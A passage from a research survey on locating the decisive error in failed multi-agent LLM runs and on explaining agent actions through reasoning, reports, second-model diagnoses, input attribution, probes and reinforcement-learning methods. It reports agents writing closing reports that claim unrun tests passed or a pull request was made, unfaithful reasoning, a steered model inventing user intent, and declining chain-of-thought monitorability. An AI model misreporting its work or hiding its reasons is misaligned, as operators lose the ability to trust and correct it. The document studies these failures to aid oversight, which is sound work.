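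Models usually found the exact step more often by reading the log step by step, but they had to judge each action before seeing its consequences, and one false alarm ends the search. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of sound steps, it would reach a mistake at step 40 in only 14% of runs (0.95³⁹). Binary search needs far fewer decisions, but all of them have to be right. A log of 64 steps takes six decisions, so a model that got each one right 80% of the time would find the step in 26% of runs (0.8⁶).

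Actual accuracy also fell as logs got longer. On Magentic-One logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three versions came close to 0%. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) still lists attribution over long traces among the field's open problems.

Zhang and colleagues also combined two versions by having the model read the whole log to name the agent at fault, then check only that agent's actions step by step. On the Magentic-One logs, this raised step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3%, but it also raised token use from 88,000 to about 149,000 per log.

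### Checking each step against rules

A model that reads a log without help has to work out what each step should have looked like. AgentRx, the method Barke and colleagues built, first writes these expectations down as rules. It generates general rules from the agents' tool descriptions and, where one exists, a policy document. At each step it adds rules based on the task and what has happened so far. Every rule has a condition that determines when it applies and a test that the step must pass. Code runs some of the tests, and a language model judges the rest.

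In a simulated online shop, for example, an agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a rule that this number had to match the tool's output, counted the options again and recorded the mismatch with the relevant part of the trace. After checking the whole run, AgentRx gives a language model the trace, the list of broken rules and a checklist of failure types. The model picks the first step whose broken rules are enough to explain the failure, though it can overrule the rule checks.

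Showing the broken rules to a GPT-5 judge raised step accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7% on the customer-service runs and from 51.9% to 61.5% on a mixed set from earlier benchmarks. On Magentic-One runs, which are longer, accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 34.1%, or to 35.6% when the judge also had the checklist. Accuracy on the cloud-incident runs was above 80% with or without the rules, but the median run had only three steps. AgentRx named the right agent in 67% of the customer-service runs and 71% of the Magentic-One runs. A cheaper version that generates all the rules at once cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

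A broken rule can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the Orchestrator wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned the rest of the work around it. At step 51, a content filter blocked the run. AgentRx attributed the failure to the filter, which was a real problem but came long after the decisive error.

### Changing a step and running it again

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used corrections and reruns to label failed runs without human annotators. The language model DeepSeek-R1 received the run, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting from the first step, it proposed a small correction that was not supposed to give the solution away, and the agents continued from the corrected step. If they still failed, the program restored the original action and moved on to the next step. It labeled the first step whose correction led to success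 as the one where the failure began.

They obtained more examples by introducing errors into successful runs. The program altered one action and let the agents continue. If the run then failed, the program labelled the altered step as the decisive error. The location of the error is certain in these runs, but the errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

A rerun that succeeds by luck can produce a wrong label. Suppose a plain rerun of a task succeeds one time in ten and five sound steps come before the faulty one. The chance that at least one of the five reruns for those steps succeeds, placing the label too early, is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A correction that reveals part of the solution would also shift the label earlier. Repeating each rerun several times would reduce the problem but require several times as many runs.

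The labels were for training AgenTracer-8B, a small model that reads a log once and identifies the step where the failure began without rerunning anything. Half of its training reward was for identifying the right agent, and half was for getting close to the right step. An answer one step away received 61% of the step reward, and an answer two steps away received 14%. When it wasn't given the correct answers to the questions, the trained model reached a step accuracy of 37.3% on the short Who&When logs and 20.7% on the Magentic-One logs, up from 5.6% and 3.5% before training. This was roughly level with Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger general-purpose model, which scored 38.8% and 19.0%.

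Training on such labels may not generalize to other runs. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trained an even smaller model on an extended version of TracerTraj. The model identified the right agent in 81.0% of held-out runs and the right step in 63.3%, but it identified the right step in only 20.1% of the Who&When logs. The two benchmarks differ in both their runs and their labelling, so either could explain the drop. Even so, adding the small model's predictions to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompt raised that model's step accuracy on Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%.

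### Following an error through the run

In the boiler run, the wrong price appears in the draft and again in the email that the customer receives. Someone checking each step separately could flag all of these, although only the searcher introduced the error. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate the source of an error from the steps that merely pass it on. Their method, EMFA, works in five stages:

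1. It finds the step where the failure became visible, usually the final answer.
2. It turns the log into a dependency graph, in which an arrow from one step to another means that the second used information from the first.
3. It follows the arrows backwards from the failure to collect the relevant steps, then goes through them in chronological order. A language model marks where each error entered, where later steps passed it on or changed it, and whether anyone corrected it. The model also looks separately for loops in which the agents kept trying the same thing without progress.
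4. It selects at most two suspects from the error paths and two from the loops.
5. A language model considers, for each suspect, whether correcting that step would have prevented the failure.

In the boiler run, the arrows would lead back from the email to the draft and from the draft to the old price list. Loops need separate treatment because an agent that repeats a failed search ten times may produce no false information to trace. When Liao and colleagues removed the loop analysis, step accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3% on the short logs, but only from 32.8% to 31.0% on the Magentic-One logs.

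EMFA's last stage uses hypothetical corrections without rerunning the agents, so it needs less computation than replay, but its conclusions remain untested. EMFA also has rules for dividing blame, for instance between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out. These rules may happen to match the habits of the Who&When annotators. Liao and colleagues tested EMFA only on that benchmark, so it isn't clear how well the rules would work elsewhere.

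DCFA also builds a dependency graph, then estimates how much the final answer would improve if it corrected steps near the one it first suspected. This takes about 300 seconds per log, compared with 15 seconds for a single reading. The estimation stage takes up most of that time and raises accuracy, averaged over the two types of log, from 30.1% to 32.7%. DCFA also appears to use the correct answer to the original question as an input, which an operator often doesn't have.

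### The best results so far

Newer general-purpose models have caught up with these specialised methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests several 2026 models by prompting them directly on part of Who&When. The table compares these models' results with earlier ones. The short logs average about nine steps, and the Magentic-One logs have between 5 and 130.

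| Method | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Magentic-One: agent | Magentic-One: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, all at once (2025) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (2025) | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o, binary search (2025) | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| AgenTracer-8B (2025) | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |
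| EMFA with GPT-4o (2026) | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted (2026) | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Opus 4.8, prompted (2026) | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Opus 5, prompted (2026) | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

With the best of six models, DCFA found the exact step in 53.2% of the short logs, though it apparently had access to the correct answers. So by late 2026 the best methods found the exact step in about half of the short logs and between a third and two fifths of the Magentic-One logs. The GPT-4o scores from 2025 are now mainly of historical interest. The newest models in Zheng and colleagues' comparison are Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and later models may well do better.

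The ranking of the leading methods means little because they were tested on so few logs. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short logs and 28 Magentic-One logs. If that was the test set, Opus 4.8 found the right step in 11 of the 28 Magentic-One logs and Opus 5 in 10. Opus 4.8's true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 58%. EMFA's lead over the previous best method on the Magentic-One logs, 32.8% to 29.3%, is a difference of two logs out of 58.

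Liao and colleagues also ran EMFA with three newer open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and all three did worse than GPT-4o. The newer models may be weaker at this task, or the prompts may suit GPT-4o better.

### What a complete record adds

Who&When contains what the agents wrote but not everything they read. If an agent gives last year's price, its output alone doesn't show whether it ignored this year's list or never received it. If it never received the list, the mistake was somebody else's. In the Yankees run, a record of the Web Surfer's input could show whether it saw the whole batting table. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When logs, a developer couldn't reliably identify the faulty step from the outputs.

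TraceElephant records every prompt, message and tool result, along with each agent's settings. GPT-4o was given tools for searching this record and told the correct answer or test result. It named the right agent in 66% of the runs and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and settings, these figures fell to 54% and 17%, and most of the drop came from removing the inputs. Developers who keep complete records should therefore get more accurate diagnoses of where a failure began.

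Chen and colleagues also had the program test its diagnoses. It selected up to three suspect steps, reran the agents with guidance to avoid the suspected mistake, and checked whether the next three steps improved. This raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3% and hardly changed agent accuracy.

The position of the error mattered more. In Magentic-One runs, the program found 52% of the decisive errors that occurred in the last third of the trace, but only 8% of those in the first third. The pointers are therefore least reliable for early errors, where they would help most because the operator has the most to read between cause and symptom.

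### What models represent but don't report

A model might fail at attribution because it can't recognise the faulty step, or because it recognises the step but still gives the wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues tried to distinguish these two causes in seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. While a model read a log, they recorded its internal state at the end of each step. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these states which step the annotators had blamed.

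The probe was more accurate than the model's own answers for every model and both types of log. With the best prompt, Qwen 7B, the largest model, found the right step in 14.3% of the short logs, while the probe found it in 47.6%. On the Magentic-One logs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain the information but fail to express it.

However, the probe was trained on labelled logs, so it could learn which kinds of step the annotators tended to blame. The prompted model was given no such examples, which may explain part of the gap.

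A second experiment gives the conclusion more support. Attention heads are small components that determine which parts of the text a model draws on. Zheng and colleagues identified one group of heads that tended to focus on the faulty step and another that contributed most to the step number in the model's answer. Their procedure, called grafting, takes a vote among the first group to pick a step and feeds the result into the second. Grafting beat the best prompt for all seven models on both types of log. Qwen 7B's step accuracy rose from 14.3% to 30.2% on the short logs, but only from 7.1% to 10.7% on the Magentic-One logs. The same objection partly applies to grafting, because Zheng and colleagues used labelled logs to choose the heads. Still, the result shows that the model's attention contains a usable signal. It is unknown whether the much larger models in the table have a similar gap.

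### How much reading a pointer saves

A pointer can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose a trace has n steps, and a method directs the reader to a window of w steps that contains the decisive error with probability a. The reader checks the window first. If the error isn't there, which happens with probability 1 − a, the reader goes back and reads the whole trace. The expected amount of reading is

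w + (1 − a)n.

Without a pointer, the reader reads all n steps, so the pointer saves work if w + (1 − a)n < n, or a > w/n. For a trace of 80 steps, a window of 10 and an accuracy of 50%, the reader reads 10 + 0.5 × 80 = 50 steps on average instead of 80. The pointer would break even at an accuracy of 12.5%, which is about how often a randomly placed window would contain the error. In this model, a pointer therefore saves reading if it is more accurate than chance.

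The relevant measure here is how often a method lands near the error, which is higher than its step accuracy. On the Magentic-One logs, GPT-4o, given each whole log at once, found the exact step in about 4% of cases but came within five steps in 43%. Wang and colleagues give the average length of these logs as 51.6 steps. Suppose someone first read the 11 steps centered on the predicted one, then read the full log if the error wasn't there. If accuracy didn't depend on length, they would read an average of 11 + 0.57 × 52, or roughly 41 steps, which is about a fifth less than reading every log in full. Accuracy actually falls with length, so the saving would be smaller on the longest logs.

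The calculation also assumes that a reader without a pointer reads the whole trace. A reader who starts at the beginning and recognises the decisive error on reaching it would stop about halfway on average. In the 80-step trace, that reader would read 40 steps without the pointer and 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30 with it. The saving falls from 30 steps to 10, and the break-even accuracy doubles to 25%.

The most important assumption is that the reader recognises a wrong pointer. This can be difficult, because a suspicious step may be a real mistake without being the decisive one, like the blocked step in the PDF run. Let r be the probability that the reader notices that the window doesn't contain the decisive error. The expected reading is then w + (1 − a)rn, and the reader accepts a wrong diagnosis with probability (1 − a)(1 − r). For the same 80-step trace:

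| Chance of recognising a wrong pointer | Expected reading | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 steps | 0% |
| 50% | 30 steps | 25% |
| 0% | 10 steps | 50% |

The reader who never questions the pointer finishes with the least reading and is wrong half the time.

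## Explaining why a language-model agent acted

An operator who has found the faulty step still has to decide what to repair, and that depends on why the agent took the step. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that issues a refund in response to a question about a delayed shipment. The refund is easy to find in the trace. If the agent's instructions encourage refunds, the operator should rewrite the instructions, but if a stored memory prompted this refund, the operator should remove the memory.

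An explanation of the refund could come from the reasoning the agent wrote before acting, the report it wrote afterwards, a second model that reads the trace, or measurements of how the agent's model responds to its input.

The question of why an agent acted can also have more than one correct answer. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a reservation. If an auditor asks what justified the cancellation, the answer is a policy in the agent's instructions and the customer's confirmation, but if the auditor asks where the reservation number came from, the answer is the customer's original request. An explanation that correctly answers one of these questions can be useless to someone asking the other.

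### Faithfulness and how to test it

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the action. It can be plausible and true without being faithful. Suppose an agent refunds a customer and says it did so because the shipment was late. The shipment was late, and lateness is a sensible reason for a refund. But if the agent would have refunded an on-time shipment too, lateness doesn't explain the refund.

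The most direct test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the action changes. To test the memory, an operator could delete it from the agent's input and rerun the agent from that point. Because reruns vary, the operator needs several runs with the memory and several without it. If the agent issued a refund in nine of ten runs with the memory and one of ten without it, the memory would clearly matter. But the test can miss a cause that has a substitute. If two memories described refunds favorably and either was enough to prompt the agent to issue one, deleting only one memory would not change the action.

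*From Evidence to Action* (2026) applied this kind of test to ten combinations of models and agent software. Agents sometimes acted even when the researchers withheld the evidence that should have decided the matter. The agents responded more to a conflicting claim from the requester than to missing evidence. If an agent would have acted without the record, "I checked the record first" may be a poor explanation of its action, even when the trace shows that it did check.

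### The reasoning an agent writes before acting

The model receives its instructions, the earlier messages and the tool results, then generates reasoning followed by an action. This reasoning gives the operator an explanation without extra work, but the software often doesn't save it. In the coding sessions studied in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, only 11.5% of the records contained any separate reasoning, and the median passage was 40 characters long.

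Written reasoning can mislead by leaving out a cause. To measure how often this happens, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that an expert favours answer A. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where the hint changed the answer. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

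A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who read only the answers would have missed most of them. The rates also depend on how researchers classify the text. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The test can measure acknowledgement only when a model uses the hints.

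Another test is to delete part of the reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. In the general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the sentences were necessary for the answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics problems, 54% were necessary. However, a sentence can be unnecessary because another one repeats it, and the study used questions with short answers rather than tasks for agents.

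When an agent has to work out what to do from a changing situation, its reasoning can matter much more. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked agents to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model write reasoning for each, then swapped the two passages. With its original reasoning, Qwen3-8B did not move the locked file in any of 114 pairs. With the reasoning written for the other history, it moved the file in 43 pairs, even though the history still showed the file as locked. It moved the file about as often (45 pairs) when the file was unlocked.

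The reasoning therefore had a strong effect on the action, but not in every case. When the file's lock had changed during the run, swapping the passages still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) reports a robot experiment in which researchers inverted the action stated in the reasoning, for instance from "grasp" to "release". The gripper command changed in only 18.8% of the edited stretches of movement, a smaller share than when they replaced the reasoning with gibberish.

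An operator can check some of an agent's reasoning without running an experiment, by asking whether the decision follows from the reasoning and whether the action matches the decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) applied both checks to agents playing poker. The action contradicted the stated decision in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, depending on the model, but the decision often didn't follow from the reasoning. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed only 16.7% to justify staying in. It correctly restated a rule to raise in this situation, then decided only to call because the hand was "marginal". Such misapplied rules accounted for a third of Haiku's errors that Wang could interpret, and nearly all were too cautious.

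Wang also found that a careless check can make agents' actions look much less consistent with their reasoning than they are. A program that searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" reported a mismatch with the action in 22% to 26% of cases. The reasoning often mentioned several options, and the program picked the wrong one.

Even incomplete reasoning can help people notice problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. This advantage may not last, because OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from previous models (quoted in The Stack, *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*).

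### The report an agent writes afterwards

An agent writes its closing report from whatever remains in its prompt at the end of the run. The operator, who often has not watched any of the work, receives a short account of what the agent did and achieved.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* compares such reports with what the agents did in 5,851 real coding sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session. This figure understates how much the reports covered, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. "I read the configuration files" would count as one action even if the agent had opened ten files. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. With those numbers, a report could be matched to at most 7% of the actions.

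On average, agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps in their stated plans. When an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to match what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more the sequence of actions in its report resembled the plan instead (a correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions). The measure is coarse because it sorts all actions into six types and most reports contain few claims. Still, when an agent departs from its plan, an operator who relies on its report may learn what the agent intended rather than what it did.

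Reports also contain claims about work the agent never did. One included the statement "All tests pass", although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. According to another, the agent had created a pull request (a proposal to merge code changes), but it had only looked at existing records. An operator can catch such errors quickly by searching the log for the command that would have done the work.

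How much a report leaves out isn't a good warning sign either. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from reports was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

### Diagnosis by a second model

A second model can read the trace after the run and return a diagnosis that cites particular steps. AgentScope, a tool introduced in *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026), does this in three stages. It first turns the trace into a graph that records each step's purpose, reasoning, action and result. It then checks the graph for ten kinds of failure, using a separate test for each. To detect an action that doesn't fit the agent's reasoning, for example, a language model compares the purpose of the previous step with the tool the agent called and the values it supplied, then answers yes or no and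 gives a reason. Finally, AgentScope chooses one of the suspected failures as the decisive error.

This is easier to check than a general summary because the operator can open the cited steps. Its accuracy in locating the faulty step ranged from 25.4% to 77.8% on the short Who&When logs, and the top figure is well above the other results for those logs. On the Magentic-One logs, its accuracy was at most 34.5%.

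A diagnosis that cites a specific step can still seem more credible than it should, because the mistake at that step may be real but not the one that caused the failure. The second model infers the cause from the same text the operator can read, and it may judge the agent too leniently. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, a language model judged whether session logs supported 99 claims from agents' reports. It accepted 67% of the claims, while a human check of the same claims accepted 36%.

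### Failure labels and what they explain

A taxonomy of failures gives operators and diagnostic models a shared vocabulary. Bi and colleagues derived AgentScope's labels from their own reading of failed runs and from earlier lists:

| Group | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Wrong context | The agent uses irrelevant, invalid or misleading information |
| | Instruction unfollowing | The agent departs from its instructions |
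| | Insufficient context | The model's input lacks information it needs |
| | Context miss | The agent overlooks information it already has |
| Control flow | Termination miss | The agent continues after completing the task |
| | Premature termination | The agent stops too early |
| | Step loop | The agent repeats earlier steps for no good reason |
| Action | Action mismatch | The action contradicts the agent's reasoning |
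| | Invocation issue | The agent calls a tool incorrectly |
| | Execution failure | A tool or command fails while running |

A label can narrow down the repair. "Insufficient context" suggests giving the agent more information, while "context miss" suggests making existing information easier to notice. The choice between them may depend on a record of what the agent saw, as with the batting table in the Yankees run. But labels describe a failure more than they explain it. For example, "step loop" means that the agent kept repeating itself, but it doesn't identify the cause.

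Bi and colleagues tested whether models assign the labels correctly by introducing faults of known types into successful runs, much as AgenTracer did. This avoids disputes over the correct label, though these planted faults, too, may differ from natural ones.

The refund could receive at least two labels. The agent relied on a memory that had little to do with the question (wrong context), and it didn't provide the update the customer wanted (instruction unfollowed). If the agent had written in its reasoning that it would look up the shipment, the refund would also be an action mismatch. AgentScope keeps all the candidate labels, with the evidence for each, until its last stage, when it selects the one whose later effects best explain the bad outcome. One label per run makes failures easy to count, but it can hide a second fault that needs a separate fix. An operator who deleted the memory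 might find that the agent stopped issuing refunds but still didn't answer the question.

### Tracing an action back to the input

Measuring how each part of the input affects the action can reveal a cause that the agent never mentioned. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) calls this trajectory attribution and defines it as ranking the earlier parts of a run by how much they contributed to a later behaviour.

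Qian and colleagues reveal the run to the model one item at a time. An item can be a customer's message, a memory, a thought or a tool result. After each one, they calculate how probable the model considers the action it eventually took. If C₁ to Cᵢ are the items revealed so far and a is the action, the score of item i is

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the refund had a probability of 2% after the customer's message and 40% once the model had also seen the memory. The memory's score would be log(0.40/0.02), or about 3.0, while an item that left the probability unchanged would score zero. For each sentence in the highest-scoring items, the method then measures how far removing the sentence lowers the probability and how well the sentence supports the action on its own. In the refund case, the method pointed to a memory of earlier refunds that had received high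 scores.

The result depends on the order of the items, so if two memories contain the same information, the first gets most of the credit. If the agent writes "I will issue a refund" just before doing so, that thought will score highly, but the operator will learn little from it. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities, which providers of commercial models may not offer. Qian and colleagues tested it on only eight runs, which they constructed themselves.

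Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues avoid the need for access by using small open models to analyse a closed model's trace. The auditor's question directs the search, so the method can look separately for the policy behind a cancellation and the source of the reservation number. They assembled 1,396 such questions and tested the complete system on 1,041. The system found the right source for 64.5% of those, compared with 60.4% for the best large model. The right source shows where the basis for an action appears in the trace, but another part of the input may have influenced the agent more.

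### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with full access to a model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on these activations to predict whether two reasoning models would call a tool. The probes scored above 0.90 before the models had written any reasoning, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

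An early signal could predict a decision without causing it. To test whether the signal affects the decision, Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated the average difference between the activations that preceded a tool call and those that didn't. They added this difference to the activations or subtracted it from them. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions in reasoning mode, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. A similar adjustment taken from an unrelated task did not reverse any decisions.

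In one example, a user wrote "play baby Shark", but the only available tool changed the volume. Normally, Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. After the adjustment, it identified the same problem but reasoned that the user might want the volume tool anyway, and set the volume to 100. Nothing in its reasoning indicated that the adjustment had caused the call. Two judge models classified the reversed decisions in this part of the experiment and agreed on 58. In 53 of those, they found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, default values or user intentions to justify the call.

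This is compatible with the finding that swapping an agent's reasoning changes its action. An early tendency can shape the reasoning, which then shapes the action. The reasoning would be a cause of the action but would leave out the earlier tendency. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens when nobody is altering the activations.

Internal evidence can also mislead, because a model may contain information it doesn't use. Mouseli and Moayedi found that Qwen3-8B, when answering without reasoning, could almost perfectly tell which files were locked if their locks hadn't changed. Yet 106 of the 112 forbidden commands it directed at log files in that mode involved files whose locks hadn't changed. An operator who asked the agent whether such a file was locked would have received the right answer and might have wrongly concluded that the agent had misread the rule. Probes for the state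 of the locks were also only slightly more accurate than a simple classifier based on the words in the prompt (0.79 against 0.77), so they may have revealed little that wasn't already visible in the trace.

### Why scores for one prediction explain little about a run

Many older explanation methods, including the well-known SHAP and LIME, score the features of an input by their influence on a single prediction. SHAP averages how much the prediction changes when a feature is added to different combinations of the other features. LIME makes small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. Either method can show, for example, which words led a program to classify a job advertisement as an IT job.

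In a run, much of the input to each step comes from earlier steps. In the earlier example of the team that emailed a customer last year's boiler price, a score for the writer's step could correctly show that the price came from the old price list, but not why the searcher had opened that list. Explaining that would require another set of scores for the searcher's step, whose input came partly from the planner. As in a binary search, one wrong answer along the way would make the result wrong.

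In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared the two settings. For a simple classifier of job advertisements, the ranking of important words stayed stable when the researchers slightly altered the data, with a correlation of 0.86. For agents, they collected runs on airline customer-service tasks and had GPT-5 check the trace of each run for six kinds of problem. GPT-5 flagged inconsistent tracking of the situation in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere reports 22 failures and 28 successes.

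Several other flags were poor guides to failure. GPT-5 flagged problems with noticing and recovering from errors in 68% of failed runs and 68% of successful runs. It flagged incorrect tool use more often in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%). Finding either flag on a failed run would therefore give an operator little reason to think it explained the failure.

Chaduvula and colleagues then trained a simple model to predict success from the six flags and used SHAP to explain its predictions. SHAP ranked "intent alignment", whether the agent's actions fitted the user's goal, as the most influential flag. This ranking may help a developer decide which problem to study across many runs, but it can't identify the step where a particular run went wrong, because the model's inputs were the flags and not the steps. They didn't apply SHAP to what the agent read at each step, so the experiment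 provides less evidence about that use. They accept that SHAP scores could be informative if they came with the agent's alternatives at each step and a way to connect the steps.

### Four explanations of one refund

Suppose the refund run has five steps: the customer asks about the shipment, the agent retrieves the memory, it writes a thought, it issues the refund, and it writes a report. The operator might receive the following explanations, whose wording is invented here:

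| Source | Explanation | What the trace can confirm | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the action | "The shipment is late and the customer is unhappy, so I should issue a refund." | The customer asked about a delay but not for a refund. | Low: read two steps |
| Report afterwards | "I checked the refund policy and resolved the complaint with a refund." | The agent issued a refund but never looked up the policy during the run. | Low: search for a policy lookup |
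| Second model's diagnosis | "Wrong context: the customer wanted an update (step 1), but the agent followed a memory of a well-rated refund (step 2) and issued another (step 4)." | All three steps exist and match their descriptions. Reading them can't confirm that the agent followed the memory. | Moderate: read three steps, then rerun to test the cause |
| Input attribution | "The memory at step 2 raised the probability of a refund more than any other item." | The memory was in the input. The trace doesn't contain the probabilities. | High: recalculate the probabilities or rerun the agent |

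The report contains the most obvious error, which the operator can find in seconds. The reasoning is harder to fault because it contains no false statement about the shipment, although it omits the memory. The diagnosis and the attribution both suggest the right repair, but the operator can't confirm either by reading alone. Rerunning the agent ten times with the memory and ten times without it would test both. The operator should first replace the refund tool with a simulated one, because the test could otherwise pay out real money.

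## Explaining game-playing and robot agents

Many methods for explaining agents are older than language-model agents. Researchers developed them for programs that play video games or control robots, which often learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning). These agents don't write reasoning or reports. The trace of a game contains only the agent's observations, actions and points, so an explanation has to come from the agent's calculations or from how its behaviour changes when somebody alters the situation.

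### How a reinforcement-learning agent chooses

At each step, the agent observes a state s (such as the position and health of everything on a game map), takes an action a and receives a reward, a number that may be negative. Over many games, it learns to estimate Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect from then on after taking action a in state s. Later rewards usually count for less. With a typical discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 100 that arrives three steps later adds about 73 to the estimate. Once trained, the agent takes the action with the highest Q in each state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy.

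### Saliency maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect the agent's choice. One way to make it is to alter one part of the state s, giving s′, and recalculate Q. The larger the difference between Q(s, a) and Q(s′, a), the brighter that part appears on the map. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) made five kinds of change to the state of a simple strategy game: they removed a tank, turned friends into enemies, made large objects small, swapped cities for forts, and altered an object's health by 30%.

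A saliency map shows that an object matters but not how. In the game Ms. Pac-Man, a bright ghost could mean that the agent is fleeing from it or, after eating an energy pill, chasing it, so the viewer has to supply the reason. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps and found that the explanations they drew from them were often subjective and impossible to disprove. They proposed turning each explanation into a prediction and testing it by changing the game. If the agent is fleeing, moving the ghost to the agent's other side should make the agent turn round. After trying this approach on three types of map in Atari games, they concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it. Most researchers still use the maps for exploration, according to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic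 Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which found only two studies that had begun to analyse them systematically.

Saliency maps work better when the agent's fault is attending to something irrelevant. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Greydanus and colleagues added hint pixels to a game's screen. The maps helped people without AI training spot agents that relied on the hints and ignored the rest of the game. People didn't have to work out what the agent intended, because any reliance on those pixels was a fault.

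### Reward decomposition

If an agent values one action at 65 and another at 30, an operator can tell which it prefers and by how much, but not why. Reward decomposition divides these totals by source. The designer sorts the rewards into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends, and the agent learns a separate estimate Q_c(s, a) for each type c. The estimates add up to the total:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a).

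To explain why the agent preferred action a₁ to a₂, the operator subtracts one set of estimates from the other, type by type. Suppose an agent has to attack one of two enemy forts. The strong fort will cost it a lot of health and the weak fort very little. The agent attacks the strong one, based on these (invented) estimates:

| Reward type | Attack strong fort | Attack weak fort | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
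| Damage to enemy forts | +120 | +150 | −30 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −40 | −110 | +70 |
| Damage to towns | −15 | −10 | −5 |
| Total Q | 65 | 30 | +35 |

The second row shows an error in the agent's estimate of damage to friends, which can't be seen from the totals. The agent expects to lose 110 points for harming its friends if it attacks the weak fort, even though neither action attacks a friendly fort. Without that row, it would have chosen the weak fort by 140 points to 105.

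Anderson and colleagues found this kind of fault in their own agent and traced it to the training. Agents make some random moves while they learn, so that they try actions they would otherwise avoid. The share of random moves fell from 90% to 10% during training, and some of those moves hit friendly forts. The learning algorithm, SARSA, included the resulting penalties in its estimates of future reward. The finished agent no longer made random moves, but its estimates still included the penalties, and they included more of them the longer the agent was expected to survive. The agent gave attacking the strong fort a higher value partly because the attack would shorten its life. A developer who understood this could retrain the agent with an algorithm that leaves random moves out of its estimates.

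The bars that display these numbers are faithful in one important respect, because their sum determines the agent's choice. But they don't explain why the agent predicts a loss of 110 points. To explain that, the developer could make a saliency map for this one estimate, as Anderson and colleagues did. Dividing rewards into types also requires the types to be meaningful, so there is little to divide when an agent receives a point only for winning.

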